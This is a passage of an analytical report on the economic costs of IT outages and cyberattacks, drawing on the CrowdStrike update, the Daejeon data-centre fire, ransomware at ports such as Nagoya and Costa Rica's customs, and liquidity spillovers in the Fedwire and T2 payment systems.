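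### The CrowdStrike update, July 2024

CrowdStrike's faulty update of 19 July 2024 was available for only 78 minutes, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). It crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices but no Mac or Linux computers. According to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), those devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many businesses running critical services use CrowdStrike.

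The update instructed CrowdStrike's program to read a 21st value when the program supplied only 20. The mismatch had been present since February, but four earlier updates had not used the 21st value, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). As at Rogers, the earlier successes were poor evidence of safety because they had not triggered the flaw.

CrowdStrike sent the update to all its customers at once. If it had started with 1% of the machines and waited, the flaw would have crashed about 85,000. The company now releases updates in stages, which leaves the shared component in place but limits how many copies can fail before someone notices.

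The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was a clear test of whether American hospitals' systems fail independently. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, repeatedly checked whether hospitals' internet services responded. In the two weeks before the CrowdStrike update, connections for sharing patient records averaged 6 outages a day, with a standard deviation of 3.7. On 19 July, the day of the update, they had 128, about 33 standard deviations above the average. If the hospitals' outages were independent, such a day would practically never happen.

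The researchers found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals that day. They inferred the cause from the timing, so the figure may include some unrelated outages, but coincidence cannot plausibly explain most of the increase. A service that appeared to be down from outside may also still have worked inside the hospital.

Repair was slow because someone had to go to each crashed machine. The record-sharing connections were down for a median of 5.1 hours, but some hospital services were down for more than two days. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

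The best-known estimate of the CrowdStrike outage's cost, $5.4 billion, comes from the insurer Parametrix. It counts lost revenue and extra expenses at Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. Lost revenue overstates lost value added, especially where customers came back the following week. But the estimate also omits smaller firms, most foreign ones, and any supplier that lost orders even though its own computers worked. It could therefore be higher or lower than the true economic loss.

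### The Daejeon fire, September 2025

The systems in South Korea's government data centre in Daejeon had different owners and purposes, but they shared a building. On 26 September 2025 a lithium-ion battery exploded there. The fire destroyed 96 systems, including the national grievance portal and civil servants' internal work platform, and another 551 that had not burned had to shut down (MLex's *South Korea scrambles to restore core government systems after data-center fire* (2025)).

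Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that only 28 of the 647 systems had a standby server that could take over, and that none of the 96 destroyed systems did. Without a standby server, a ministry that has a copy of its data must still find new machines and rebuild its system before it can work again.

By the morning of 29 September, 47 systems were running again, including the main public-services portal, Government24, and the Post Office's financial services (Asia Business Daily, *As of the morning of the 29th, 47 out of 647 systems*). But the government expected the 96 destroyed systems to take up to a month to restore (Lee, 2025, *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*).

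That was too optimistic. Three weeks after the fire, 357 systems were running out of a total that officials had revised to 709. Nine of the roughly 40 systems in the highest priority grade were still down (Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident*). The last systems returned on 30 December, 95 days after the fire (Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*).

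Outages after a shared failure are likely to be long, partly because many systems need the same engineers and replacement equipment at once. In the loss formula, the number of failed systems (n) and the length of the outage (d) would rise together, so multiplying their averages would understate the loss. The same happens when longer outages also cost more per day.

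## Port and customs outages and the trade they stop

When a port or customs platform stops working, most of the cargo is delayed rather than lost. But the total delay grows faster than the length of the outage, because containers keep arriving while the port is closed and a busy port has little spare capacity to catch up afterwards.

### What each system does to a container

Terminal software keeps track of where a container is, and a customs platform keeps track of whether it may enter the country. An imported container needs both:

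1. Before the ship docks, the shipping line sends ahead a list of its containers. The terminal software sets the order of unloading and a place in the yard for each one, while the customs platform lists the cargo as due.
2. Cranes unload the ship, and the terminal software records where each container ends up.
3. The importer declares the goods on the customs platform, which calculates the duty, confirms payment and picks some containers for inspection.
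4. Customs officers release the goods through the platform, or allow them to travel to a customs warehouse and clear there.
5. A truck comes to collect the container. The terminal software matches the two, directs a crane to the right stack and clears the truck to leave through the gate.

When terminal software fails, port staff can't tell where a container that has cleared customs is among the thousands in the yard, and it is often stacked under several others. If the customs platform fails instead, they can still locate the container, but nobody is allowed to take it away. A customs outage also affects more than seaports. Costa Rica's platform, TICA, handles goods entering, leaving and crossing the country, according to the law firm BLP (2022), so its failure also affects airports and land borders.

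Staff can replace some port systems with paper much more easily than others. *コンテナターミナルにおける情報セキュリティ対策等検討委員会 取りまとめ*, a report by a committee of Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), points out that the systems for admitting ships to a port process one ship at a time, and there are few enough ships for staff to manage by hand. Terminal software processes each container, and a large terminal has too much information for staff to process by hand.

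### How the queue builds

Suppose the main port of the invented economy can handle 1,000 containers a day and receives 900. An attack closes it for 5 days, so 4,500 containers are waiting when it reopens. The port can then clear 100 more containers a day than arrive, so the queue lasts another 45 days. An average of 2,250 containers are waiting over the 50 days, for a total delay of 112,500 container-days.

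In general, if T is the length of the closure in days, a the number of containers arriving each day and c the number the port can handle:

total delay = ½ × a × T² × c / (c − a)

Because T is squared, doubling the closure quadruples the delay. The table shows this along with three other changes.

| Case | Waiting at reopening | Days to clear | Total delay (container-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-day closure | 4,500 | 45 | 112,500 |
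| 10-day closure | 9,000 | 90 | 450,000 |
| 5 days, with a fallback handling 400 a day | 2,500 | 25 | 37,500 |
| 5 days, then overtime raises capacity to 1,200 | 4,500 | 15 | 45,000 |
| 5 days, then congestion cuts capacity to 950 | 4,500 | 90 | 213,750 |

The fallback handles less than half of the normal traffic but cuts the delay by two-thirds, because the queue is shorter and clears faster. Congestion lengthens the delay. Arnold and colleagues describe how finding and moving a container gets slower as the stacks on the dock grow, so a port may work below its usual capacity when it needs extra capacity to clear the backlog. In the table, losing 5% of capacity nearly doubles the delay.

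If each container is worth $40,000 and a day's delay costs 0.8% of that, the 5-day closure costs $36 million and the 10-day closure costs $144 million. The total quadruples because the loss formula multiplies the daily loss by the number of days, and both double. The daily loss rises from $7.2 million to $14.4 million.

Spare capacity matters as much in a real estimate. Arnold and colleagues' figure of $450 million for a week's closure of Los Angeles and Long Beach depends on the ports working a third faster than normal after they reopen. If they could work only a ninth faster, like the port in the example, the backlog would take nine weeks to clear instead of three, and the cost would be about $1.1 billion.

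The order in which the port clears the queue can greatly change the cost, even though the total delay stays the same. Suppose one container in ten holds fruit that spoils after waiting 8 days. If the port clears containers in order of arrival, the 5-day closure spoils no fruit, because no container waits longer than 5 days, but the 10-day closure spoils 1,800 containers of it. Moving the fruit to the front of the queue at reopening would reduce that to about 200.

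### Nagoya, July 2023

The Port of Nagoya handles about a tenth of Japan's trade by value, according to SecurityWeek's *Japan's Nagoya Port Suspends Cargo Operations Following Ransomware Attack*. At about 6:30 a.m. on 4 July 2023, the software that runs its five container terminals stopped. An hour later, the system's printer printed a ransom note from the attackers, who had encrypted every server.

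The last terminals reopened 59 hours and 45 minutes after the failure. MLIT's timeline shows where the time went:

| Stage | Hours |
|---|---|
| Finding the problem and restoring the servers | 29½ |
| Checking the restored servers for malicious software and removing it | 19¼ |
| Repairing the link between two parts of the system | 7 |
| Comparing the records with the containers in the yard and reopening in stages | 4 |

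Half of the outage came after the servers were running again, so estimating d, the length of an outage, from the server rebuild alone would have given half the true figure. The backups contained malicious software and went back only three days. The port had a plan for natural disasters but none for a software failure.

The outage disrupted ships less than trucks. Dockworkers kept loading and unloading ships from printed instructions, and 37 ships were late, by up to about a day. Apparently none skipped Nagoya. No containers could enter or leave the port by road, which affected about 20,000 of them. In a longer outage, the yard would have filled up and unloading would have had to stop too. Working from paper also relied on staff who had worked at the port before it had computers. MLIT's committee noted a warning that ports cannot realistically prepare to do everything by hand.

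Toyota, the port's best-known customer, reported no effect on vehicle production. But Japanese officials list a brief stoppage at four of its parts sites among the attack's effects (池光 (2023), in *経済安全保障推進法に基づく制度とサイバーセキュリティに関する国土交通省の取組*), and BeyondMachines' *Port of Nagoya, Japan's largest port operations crippled by ransomware attack* (2023) reports that the company planned to stop a line that packs parts for export. The two accounts are compatible because a factory can keep building cars from the parts it has, while a packing line that cannot ship to the port soon runs out of room.

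A port's share of trade is a poor guide to the cost of an outage this short. If the 20,000 containers were worth $40,000 each and all arrived two and a half days late, the delay would have cost $16 million at 0.8% of their value per day. This estimate excludes Toyota's stopped lines and any later containers delayed by the backlog, but even a total several times larger would be small relative to Japan's economy.

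### DP World Australia and Transnet

DP World Australia, which handles roughly 40% of the country's container freight, found an intruder in its network in November 2023 and disconnected its terminals in four cities from the internet. As in Nagoya, ships could still unload, but trucks could not collect containers for about three days. The company said it cleared the backlog of some 30,000 containers within a week of reopening. By the queue formula, a port must work about 40% faster than normal to clear three days' cargo in seven. Rival terminals in the same cities stayed open during the outage.

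South African shippers had fewer alternatives when an attack hit Transnet in July 2021. Transnet runs most of the country's container terminals, so a firm that diverted cargo from Durban to Cape Town ran into the same failure. The company declared force majeure and ran its terminals by hand for about a week. Riots had closed the main road inland from Durban earlier that month, so July's trade figures don't isolate the attack's effect.

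### Costa Rica's missing loss figure

The attack on Costa Rica's finance ministry on 18 April 2022 stopped the customs system, TICA, and the main tax platform. The ministry acknowledged that it had no alternative system ready to take over immediately, according to *Tras más de 72 horas, Hacienda desconoce impacto y alcance del hackeo* (2022). The contingency plan at first covered only exports (The Mover's *Customs processes interrupted in Costa Rica* (2022)). TICA reopened on 24 June, 67 days after the attack.

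Trade slowed but did not stop. The secretariat for Central American economic integration said an alternative system had processed 3,989 operations by 28 April (Aduana News, *SIECA reports that an alternative computer mechanism allowed trade to be secured*, 2022). Imports were hit harder. A security executive told WIRED, in an article republished by Q Costa Rica, that a manual import form arrived only after ten days and took many days to process. Q Costa Rica reported that seven business associations complained about delays and a lack of raw materials.

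The loss most often cited for this outage is $38 million a day. The number seems to come from Christian Rucavado, head of the exporters' chamber, who spoke to reporters in the first week. SecurityWeek's *Cyberattack Causes Chaos in Costa Rica Government Systems* reports him saying that the chamber had no estimate of losses yet, and that Costa Rica normally exported $38 million of products a day. The WIRED article, citing local reports, gives the same number as the low end of a range of estimated losses, which treats the value of a normal day's exports as the cost of a day's outage.

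Multiplying the daily figure by 67 days gives a loss of $2.5 billion, more than 3% of the country's GDP that year. That total would be right only if every export had stopped, none had shipped later, and exporters had bought no inputs from abroad.

The other published figures have similar problems. CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, an entry in a legal database on cyber operations, puts the economic loss at about $125 million in the first 48 hours. Expeditors' *Alleged Cyberattack on Costa Rican Treasury and Customs Systems* (2022) repeats the exporters' union's claim that losses exceeded $500 million in a week. A normal week's exports were worth only $266 million, so the $500 million must include something else, perhaps delayed imports.

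Trade statistics make it hard to believe that Costa Rica permanently lost 67 days of exports to the attack. Its goods exports from January to October 2022 were 13% higher than in the same months of 2021, according to The Rio Times (2022). Losing 67 days of exports would have cut the ten-month total by 22%, so exports would have had to be on course to grow 45% without the attack.

If the country had permanently lost a tenth of its exports during the outage, or about $255 million, growth without the attack would have been between 15% and 16%, which is quite possible. The ten-month total therefore rules out a very large loss but not a serious one. Monthly figures could narrow this down, because both delayed and lost exports would cause a dip from April to June, but only delayed exports would cause a rise above trend soon afterwards.

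Even perfect export figures would leave out imports, which suffered more. Customs data may never include the output a factory loses when it lacks raw materials, and they don't include its storage bills or spoiled stock. The true loss could be much smaller than $38 million a day or, on a few of the worst days, fairly close to it.

### The argument over the 2002 lockout

Since 2002, economists have argued about mistaking the value of stopped cargo for economic loss. That year, employers locked out dockworkers at all 29 cargo ports on the US West Coast. To get a court order reopening the ports, the government had to show that the closure was damaging the national economy. Martin Associates, consultants to the employers' association, had already estimated that a ten-day closure would cost $1.94 billion a day.

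Hall (2004), in *We'd Have to Sink the Ships*, disputed the estimate. Less than 4% of it came from port and transport businesses and their workers' spending. Nearly all the rest was losses to the firms that owned the cargo, based on the assumption that 75% of each day's containerised imports would be "lost from the system" in a closure of ten days or more. Hall objected that this could happen only if the ships sank.

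Firms found many ways around the closure. Expecting trouble, they brought cargo in early, and Los Angeles and Long Beach handled a record number of containers in August 2002. Some importers of perishable goods used the Mexican port of Ensenada and trucks. Toyota could have moved its car imports to its facilities at three East Coast ports if the closure had continued. American air cargo was 19% higher in October 2002 than a year earlier, although October 2001 was a low base for comparison because it followed the September 11 attacks.

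In one survey, only 44% of supply chain managers said they had made contingency plans. Toyota stopped production at its plant in Fremont, California, and put the cost of delayed cars and parts at $80 million. Hall argues that such losses were real but uneven, and that a rival with parts in stock could gain the sales that Toyota lost.

In 2003, Martin Associates revised its estimate for the whole lockout to $15.6 billion. It assumed that 10% of imports by value were lost, instead of 75%, and included non-container cargo. Those two changes should have reduced the losses of importers and exporters by more than four-fifths. But the firm also added a cost for holding delayed stock, at 10% of the daily value of the disrupted cargo for 28 days. Hall found that cost implausible because the industry's rule of thumb is 25% of the cargo's value a year, or about 0.07% a day.

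Hall's claim that the cost of holding stock is negligible goes a little too far if it refers to the whole cost of delay. Importers pay 0.8% of the cargo's value a day to avoid delay, about twelve times the rule of thumb for holding stock, presumably because a late delivery can also mean a missed sale or an idle machine. About $258 billion of containerised cargo a year passed through the West Coast ports. If an 11-day closure took a month to clear, 41 days of cargo arrived an average of 5.5 days late, which at 0.8% a day comes to $1.3 billion.

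That is close to the main rival estimate, from the consulting firm Anderson Economic Group, which put the total loss from the lockout at $1.67 billion. Martin Associates' figure for a single day was higher than that (Los Angeles Times' *Southland would quickly feel economic effects of a port shutdown* (2014)).

| Estimate | Closure | Total | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Associates, 2001 | West Coast, 5 days | $4.7bn | $0.94bn |
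| Martin Associates, 2001 | West Coast, 10 days | $19.4bn | $1.94bn |
| Martin Associates, 2003 | West Coast, the actual lockout | $15.6bn | $1.4bn |
| Anderson Economic Group | West Coast, the actual lockout | $1.67bn | $0.15–0.17bn |
| CBO, 2006 | Los Angeles and Long Beach, 7 days | $0.5–1.1bn | $0.065–0.15bn |
| CBO, 2006 | Los Angeles and Long Beach, 3 years | $135–210bn | $0.125–0.2bn |
| Inforum, 2014 | West Coast, 20 days | $50bn | $2.5bn |

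The five-day figure, reported in the Southeast Missourian's *Port dispute could cost U.S. economy $1 billion a day*, is about a quarter of the ten-day figure, the same ratio as in the queue example. Martin Associates may have been right that the cost accelerates as a shutdown continues, even though its estimates were far too high.

The last three rows are more puzzling because they come at least partly from the same modellers. Inforum, a forecasting group at the University of Maryland, ran the simulations for CBO's three-year closure and for the top of its one-week range. Its 2014 estimate, for a report that retailers and manufacturers commissioned, was more than ten times as high per day. The 2014 scenario covered more ports, but Los Angeles and Long Beach handled two-thirds of the West Coast's container trade in 2004, so the extra ports explain only a factor of about 1.5. Growth in trade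 and the longer closure explain some of the rest.

Much of the gap between estimates probably comes from their assumptions. CBO told Inforum how much cargo to assume would enter the country by other routes. In 2014, Inforum's director, Jeffrey Werling, told the Los Angeles Times that he and his critics disagreed about how many goods would never sell. Choosing a different model will do little to resolve the disagreement until someone establishes how many sales would be lost.

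Adaptation would limit the damage from the three-year closure that CBO modeled. Arnold and colleagues assumed that, as other ports expanded, 35% of the two ports' usual imports would arrive elsewhere in the country in the first year, 55% in the second and 70% in the third. Consumer prices would still rise by an extra 2 percentage points in the first year, and employment would be lower by about a million jobs on average. But the cost per day would be at most about three times that of a one-week closure.

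### Much smaller losses at Port Everglades

Most port-closure estimates start from the value of the cargo, but *Estimating economic losses from cyber-attacks on shipping ports* (Weaver, Feddersen and colleagues, 2022) starts from the movements of individual containers at Port Everglades in Florida. The researchers used past attacks, such as the one on the shipping company Maersk in 2017, to identify which cranes, gates and roads a cyberattack might slow or stop. An optimisation program then found the cheapest way to reroute trucks and containers, and the researchers priced the remaining delays separately for seven kinds of goods.

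| Part of the port under attack | Average loss, one week in October 2017 | Average loss, May 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems of the port authority, which owns the site | $80,000 | $141,000 |
| Systems of the terminal operator | $1.2 million | $2.8 million |

An attack on the terminal operator cost 15 to 20 times as much as one on the port authority. The same kind of attack cost about twice as much in May as in October. Weaver and colleagues note that cyberattacks, unlike storms, can target a particular time and place.

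CBO's estimate of $450 million for a week's closure of Los Angeles and Long Beach is 160 to 375 times as large as these losses. Port size explains much of the difference, since the two Californian ports received 37 times as much containerised cargo by value as Port Everglades in 2004. Adjusted for port size, CBO's estimate is still four to ten times higher, and accounting for Port Everglades' growth since 2004 would widen the gap.

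The scenarios also differ in severity. CBO modeled a complete closure of the ports, while many of the simulated attacks only slowed part of one. The simulation counts direct losses from late imports, and for many kinds of goods those losses begin only after five days. It also assumes that managers find nearly the best possible recovery plan, which people working from paper during an attack will not do. Weaver and colleagues therefore present their results as a lower bound. The results are useful for ranking the systems within a port by how much their failure would cost, but are a poor basis for estimating a national loss.

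### Where substitution runs out

The critics were right about the 2002 lockout, but the United States had about 360 commercial ports and months of warning. Their argument applies less well to an attack on a single-point system in a small country.

Importers filled their warehouses in the summer of 2002 because they could see the labor dispute coming, but an attack would come without warning. For this reason alone, evidence from strikes will tend to overstate how well firms cope with attacks.

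Perishable goods also limit what firms can do. According to Hall, fruit spoilage and the diversion of table fruit to juice cost $2.3 million at Port Hueneme, a small port near Los Angeles, and a trade group put the loss to grain and wheat farmers at $4 million a day. Such losses are tiny relative to the American economy but matter more to a country whose economy depends partly on fresh produce, such as Costa Rica, where Rucavado described a race against the clock for perishable goods in cold storage.

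Hall suggests that losses may fall over time as firms move to other ports, whereas in the queue example they accelerate. The outcome depends on whether cargo can go to another port. Suppose that in the 10-day closure, half of the arriving containers go to another port from the sixth day until reopening. The total delay at the closed port is then about 267,000 container-days, or 2.4 times that of the 5-day closure. Without a second port, it is 450,000 container-days, or four times that of the 5-day closure.

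In CBO's example of electric lighting and wiring equipment, other ports would reduce the shortage from $15 million a day to $6 million by taking in $9 million of the usual imports. In a small country with no other port and no domestic production of this equipment, the shortage would be $23 million a day, nearly four times CBO's $6 million estimate.

A customs failure can produce those conditions even in a country with many ports. Air freight and the road from Ensenada helped American importers in 2002 because customs officers at the airports and the Mexican border could still clear their goods. If the national customs platform fails, rerouted cargo can't be cleared normally at any other port, airport or border post. Importers can then only use up stocks, buy from domestic producers or wait for whatever fallback the customs office can run.

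## Payment outages and the spread of liquidity shortages

Payments queue up during an outage, and one late payment can delay others because the bank waiting for the money often needs it to make its own payments. An attack on a single bank can therefore leave other banks short of money the same day.

### How banks fund their payments

Banks pay one another by moving reserves, the money they hold in accounts at the central bank. In a real-time gross settlement system, the central bank moves the full amount of each payment as soon as the paying bank sends it, and the payment is final. Fedwire in the United States and T2 in the euro area work this way.

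The alternative to gross settlement is netting. Suppose one bank owes another $300 million during the day and is owed $290 million in return. Netting moves only the $10 million difference, while gross settlement moves $590 million. Gross settlement removes the risk that a bank fails at midday with the morning's debts unpaid, but it needs far more money.

Banks can pay out more in a day than they hold at any one time because the same money can make several payments. A bank that receives $50 million at 10:00 can pay it out at 10:05. The ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025* lists three sources of money for payments in T2: incoming payments, the balance already in the account, and central bank credit that the borrower repays by the evening. Banks used this credit for less than 2% of the value they paid in 2025. T2 settled €1.93 trillion a day that year, equivalent to the euro area's annual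 GDP about every eight days.

The more reserves banks hold, the less they depend on incoming payments. In 2018, Fedwire carried about $2.85 trillion a day, while American banks held between $1.8 trillion and $2.3 trillion of reserves, so the average dollar of reserves moved less than twice a day. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the ratio of payments to reserves was about a hundred times higher. Today's banks should therefore cope better with a missing payment than banks did then.

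### A bank that can receive but not send

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, used Fedwire payments and bank balances from 2018 to simulate an attack on one of the five most active American banks. The attacked bank can receive payments but can't send them. This is realistic because Fedwire needs only the sender's instruction to make a payment, so money accumulates in the attacked bank's account even if the bank can't see it.

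The simulation works as follows:

1. Pick one of the five banks and one day in 2018. Delete every payment the bank sent that day and keep every payment it received.
2. Recalculate how much money each of the other banks would have had at the end of the day.
3. Compare this with the bank's own threshold, which is its average balance over the previous 30 days minus two standard deviations. A bank below its threshold counts as impaired.
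4. Repeat for every day of the year and for each of the five banks.

In a second version, each bank reacts to the gap between what it has paid out and what it has received since the day began. If the gap exceeds the largest one the bank had at any minute of 2018, the bank stops paying for the rest of the day, which economists call hoarding. The banks it would have paid then have less money, and some of them stop paying too.

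The invented economy can illustrate both versions. Suppose it has four banks, and on a normal day each receives as much as it pays. Bank A normally pays $300 million to B, $200 million to C and $100 million to D. One day A can't send any payments. By midday B has paid out $150 million more than it has received, and in the second version B then stops paying.

| Bank | Start of day | Threshold | End of day if only A stops | End of day if B also stops at midday |
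|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500m | – | $1,100m | $950m |
| B | $400m | $200m | $100m | $325m |
| C | $500m | $260m | $300m | $250m |
| D | $300m | $160m | $200m | $175m |

The total is $1,700 million in every column, so no money has disappeared, but it has piled up at A, where nobody can use it. If only A stops, B falls below its threshold. If B hoards, it protects itself but pushes C below the threshold instead. Hoarding could therefore raise or lower the number of impaired banks, and finding out which requires real payment data.

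### What the simulation found

On average, an attack on one of the five banks pushed 6% of the other banks below their thresholds. These banks were often very large, and together they held 38% of the assets of all banks other than the one under attack. When Eisenbach and colleagues extend the simulation to several days, the starting figure is a little over 30%. In both cases, the damage is concentrated because five banks send nearly half of all the money that moves through Fedwire, much of it to each other.

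Hoarding raised the share of impaired banks by only about 1%, but it greatly increased the value of unsent payments, to more than 2.5 times daily GDP. Much of that total was the attacked bank's own payments. The hoarding banks held back payments worth about 0.75 times daily GDP on average.

The day of the attack also mattered. On days when payments are predictably high, the share of impaired banks was 11% larger than on an average day. An attacker who knew when the target had the most to pay could raise the increase to about 25%, and the worst day for each bank was 63% worse than the average. Averages from past accidents, which happen on random days, would not reflect this effect of timing.

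Liquidity shortages spread further the longer an attack lasts. By the fifth day, banks holding almost 60% of assets had fallen below their thresholds, and 37% of banks had run out of reserves. Restoring every impaired bank to its threshold would have taken $122 billion on the first day and $1 trillion by the fifth, more than 20% of the Federal Reserve's balance sheet at the time.

An "impaired" bank, meaning one below its threshold, has an unusually low balance but may still have plenty of money. If balances followed a normal distribution, a bank would fall that far below its average about one day in 44 even without an attack. A bank whose balance hardly changes could count as impaired after a trivial shortfall. The simulation also doesn't let banks borrow from each other or from the central bank. The 38% is best read as the share of the banking system that would have to find money elsewhere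 that evening. The simulation doesn't show whether those banks could find it.

### Small banks, shared suppliers and netting systems

The largest banks also have the largest security budgets, so an attacker might prefer easier targets. Eisenbach and colleagues therefore reversed the exercise. For each day, they looked for the smallest group of lesser banks that could push at least one of the top five below its threshold if none of the group could send payments.

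| Banks under attack | Days on which it was possible, out of 250 | Median number needed | Mean number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banks with assets under $10bn | 23 | 5 | 24 |
| US banks with assets of $10bn–50bn | 101 | 3 | 10 |
| Under $10bn, including branches of foreign banks | 180 | 2 | 11 |
| $10bn–50bn, including branches of foreign banks | 250 | 1 | 1 |

Many branches of foreign banks have few assets in the United States but send very large payments, so rules that base the strictness of supervision on asset size can leave them under light supervision.

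The conditions behind the table strongly favor the attacker, however. The researchers chose each group knowing everyone's payments for that day, and on some days the large bank was close to its threshold even without an attack. Attacking 24 banks at once is also difficult, for the same reason as attacking dozens of targets in a power grid.

An attack on a shared supplier could impair several banks at once. Eisenbach and colleagues used regulators' client lists to simulate an attack on one data and systems company that serves several large and medium-sized banks. The simulated attack impaired banks holding 60% of assets on average, considerably more than an attack on any one of the five largest banks did.

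A liquidity shortage can also result from the failure of a netting system. CHIPS, a payment system for large American and foreign banks, handled about $1.7 trillion a day in 2018 but needed only a small fraction of that to settle the differences between what banks owed each other. If CHIPS failed, its members could send the same payments through Fedwire, but without netting, the additional payments would be worth about three times the banks' reserves. A list of backup systems could therefore overstate the country's protection, because Fedwire can carry the payments without reducing the money needed to settle them.

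### Why unsent payments are not lost GDP

A figure such as "2.5 times daily GDP" measures the value of unsent payments, and treating it as lost output would be a much larger error than confusing the value of a port's cargo with its losses. GDP counts only value added, while payment totals include every movement of money, even loans between banks that are repaid the next day. American GDP in 2018 was about $82 billion for each day that Fedwire was open, and Fedwire carried roughly 35 times that amount each day. Payments worth 2.5 times daily GDP were therefore only about 7% of a normal day's total.

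Transfers between financial institutions made up most of the payments that hoarding banks held back, a higher share than on a normal day by both number and value. In T2, payments on behalf of customers made up 65% of payments by number in 2025 but only 15% by value.

Most unsent payments also go out later. In the four-bank example, Bank A fails to send $600 million and Bank B holds back $225 million, a total of three times the invented economy's daily GDP. If all of it arrives a day late and interest rates are 4% a year, the recipients lose about $90,000 in interest. The payers gain the same amount by keeping the money for another day, so the country as a whole loses nothing from the delayed interest.

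The real loss comes from people and firms that can't do something because the money is missing. Suppose 15% of the $825 million is customers' payments, and a tenth of those were for purchases that now never happen. That is $12 million of sales, or $5 million of value added at the 40% used before:

$825m × 0.15 × 0.1 × 0.4 ≈ $5m

The loss is about 2% of a day's GDP, although the unsent payments were 300% of a day's GDP. The tenth is the least certain number in the calculation, and it can't be estimated from the Fedwire data. Eisenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see what the payments were for.

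They also point out that payments between banks could support a lot of activity indirectly. For example, a bank that can't borrow overnight may refuse a loan to a manufacturer the next morning. The $5 million figure would then be too low, perhaps by a lot if the outage lasted several days.

### An attack that caused a shortage

*Cyberattacks and Financial Stability* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2022) studies a real attack that tested part of this model. The attack lasted several days and hit a technology company that serves American banks. The company's name and the date are confidential. When the company discovered the attack, it took its systems offline to limit the damage, and more than 50 banks and other institutions lost their usual way of sending Fedwire payments. Their backup methods were slower, and most banks didn't switch to them quickly.

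Kotidis and Schreft used daily records of payments, reserves and loans to compare banks that relied on the company's services with banks that didn't. The latter group could still send payments normally, so its payments show what would probably have happened without the attack.

| Change in payments by the company's clients, compared with other banks | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole attack | −16.4% | −26.5% |
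| First day | −36% | −50.7% |
| First day, if the Federal Reserve had not extended its hours | – | nearly −61% |

The extension recovered about a sixth of the first day's missing value. Clients used the extra time to send larger payments rather than more payments, as the Federal Reserve advises banks to do in an emergency. A country could therefore expect a late closing time to help most with the few payments that carry most of the money, and less with the many small ones, such as wages.

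As in the simulation, the shortage spread. Banks with no connection to the technology company received less money than usual, particularly on the first day. But then it stopped spreading, because those banks still made their own payments. They found the money in different places:

- A few very large banks with high reserves drew on those reserves.
- Other large banks borrowed from other banks in the federal funds market, where American banks lend each other reserves.
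- Smaller banks, especially those with low reserves, borrowed from the Federal Reserve through its discount window, which lends to banks at short notice.

This is good evidence that not every bank below a threshold should be treated as a casualty, but also that the threshold is meaningful, since the missing payments did force banks to act.

Kotidis and Schreft warn that lending between banks might not work as well next time. A bank can borrow only from lenders that already know it, and only up to the limits they have set. If the attack had become public, lenders might have refused to deal with any bank that could have been a victim. The central bank would then have had to provide much more of the money. An attack on a larger supplier would also have left more banks short. Total Fedwire payments fell only slightly because the supplier's clients were not the largest banks.

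The study also does not measure what happened to the banks' customers. It shows that a shortage of reserves can be contained, but provides little evidence on how much output firms lost while half the clients' normal payments were missing.

### The T2 outage of February 2025

The euro area's outage of 27 February 2025 differed from the simulation and the American attack because the settlement system itself stopped. According to a Reuters reconstruction, T2S, which settles securities trades, crashed shortly after 8 a.m. Frankfurt time, and T2 followed about two hours later. Settlement resumed at 6 p.m., so T2 was down for roughly eight hours and T2S for roughly ten. The ECB reports the reverse, with roughly ten hours for T2 and eight for T2S.

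The cause was a faulty piece of storage hardware whose built-in backup failed at the same moment, which the manufacturer said it had never seen before. The crisis managers first suspected an error in the database that the two systems share. If they had been right, switching to the second site would have copied the error there. Staff searched the transactions for this error and didn't find the hardware fault until the afternoon.

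The switch to the second site began shortly before 4 p.m., nearly eight hours into the ten-hour outage, and took about an hour and a quarter. As in the Rogers outage, finding the cause took longer than fixing it.

More than 15,000 Greeks, mostly elderly or poor, had to wait for welfare payments, and many Austrians had to wait for wages and pensions. The money had moved overnight, but too late for their banks to process it in time on Friday. A Dutch broker told Reuters that some clients had to pay interest on loans they never received.

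Financial markets were much less affected. Cruise and Cooper reported on the day that European shares, bonds and currencies appeared to be trading normally. There are several likely reasons:

- Buyers and sellers of securities normally have two working days to settle a trade, so a few hours' delay on one of those days often did not matter.
- At 11:30 a.m. the central banks opened an emergency channel for the most critical payments, such as those involving other currencies or the collateral that traders owe against losses. Staff had to enter each payment by hand, and only a few dozen went through, compared with T2's normal 431,000 a day. But these were the payments most likely to cause trouble elsewhere.
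- T2 stayed open until midnight, and central bank staff worked into the early morning to clear the backlog.

It probably also helped that the outage stopped the whole system rather than one bank. When a single bank can't send payments, money piles up there and other banks run short. In this outage no bank could send or receive, so payments were delayed but every bank's balance stayed where it was. This protection covers only payments inside the system. A bank that owes dollars in New York still has to pay them, even if the euros it was going to exchange are stuck in Frankfurt.

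Very few payments seem to have been lost for good. T2 rejected an average of 74 payments a day in February 2025, the highest of any month that year, and the ECB attributes the peak to this outage. That makes about 1,500 over the month's 20 working days, which would be about 0.3% of a normal day's payments even if all of them were rejected on 27 February. This count doesn't include payments that banks or their customers decided not to attempt.

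Central bank lending was a weaker remedy in this outage than it would have been in the American case. Central banks lend against collateral, usually securities, and banks move securities through T2S. With T2 and T2S down together, some banks had trouble delivering collateral. A bank that ran short that day might have been unable to complete a loan even if the central bank was willing to lend.

Luck also played a part. Friday was the last day of the month, when many public employees, pensioners and welfare recipients receive their money. Alistair Milne, an economist at Loughborough University, told Reuters that if the outage had continued, banks would have had to decide whether to credit customers' accounts on trust. Doing so would have meant lending to customers they hadn't checked, while refusing could have left some unable to pay their rent.

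An attacker could use the calendar to choose a day when T2 is likely to be busy. In 2025, the value of T2 payments peaked on 30 April, at 52% above average, and the number of payments peaked on 30 June, at 58% above average. Both dates were the last day of a month.

### Short outages and misleading averages

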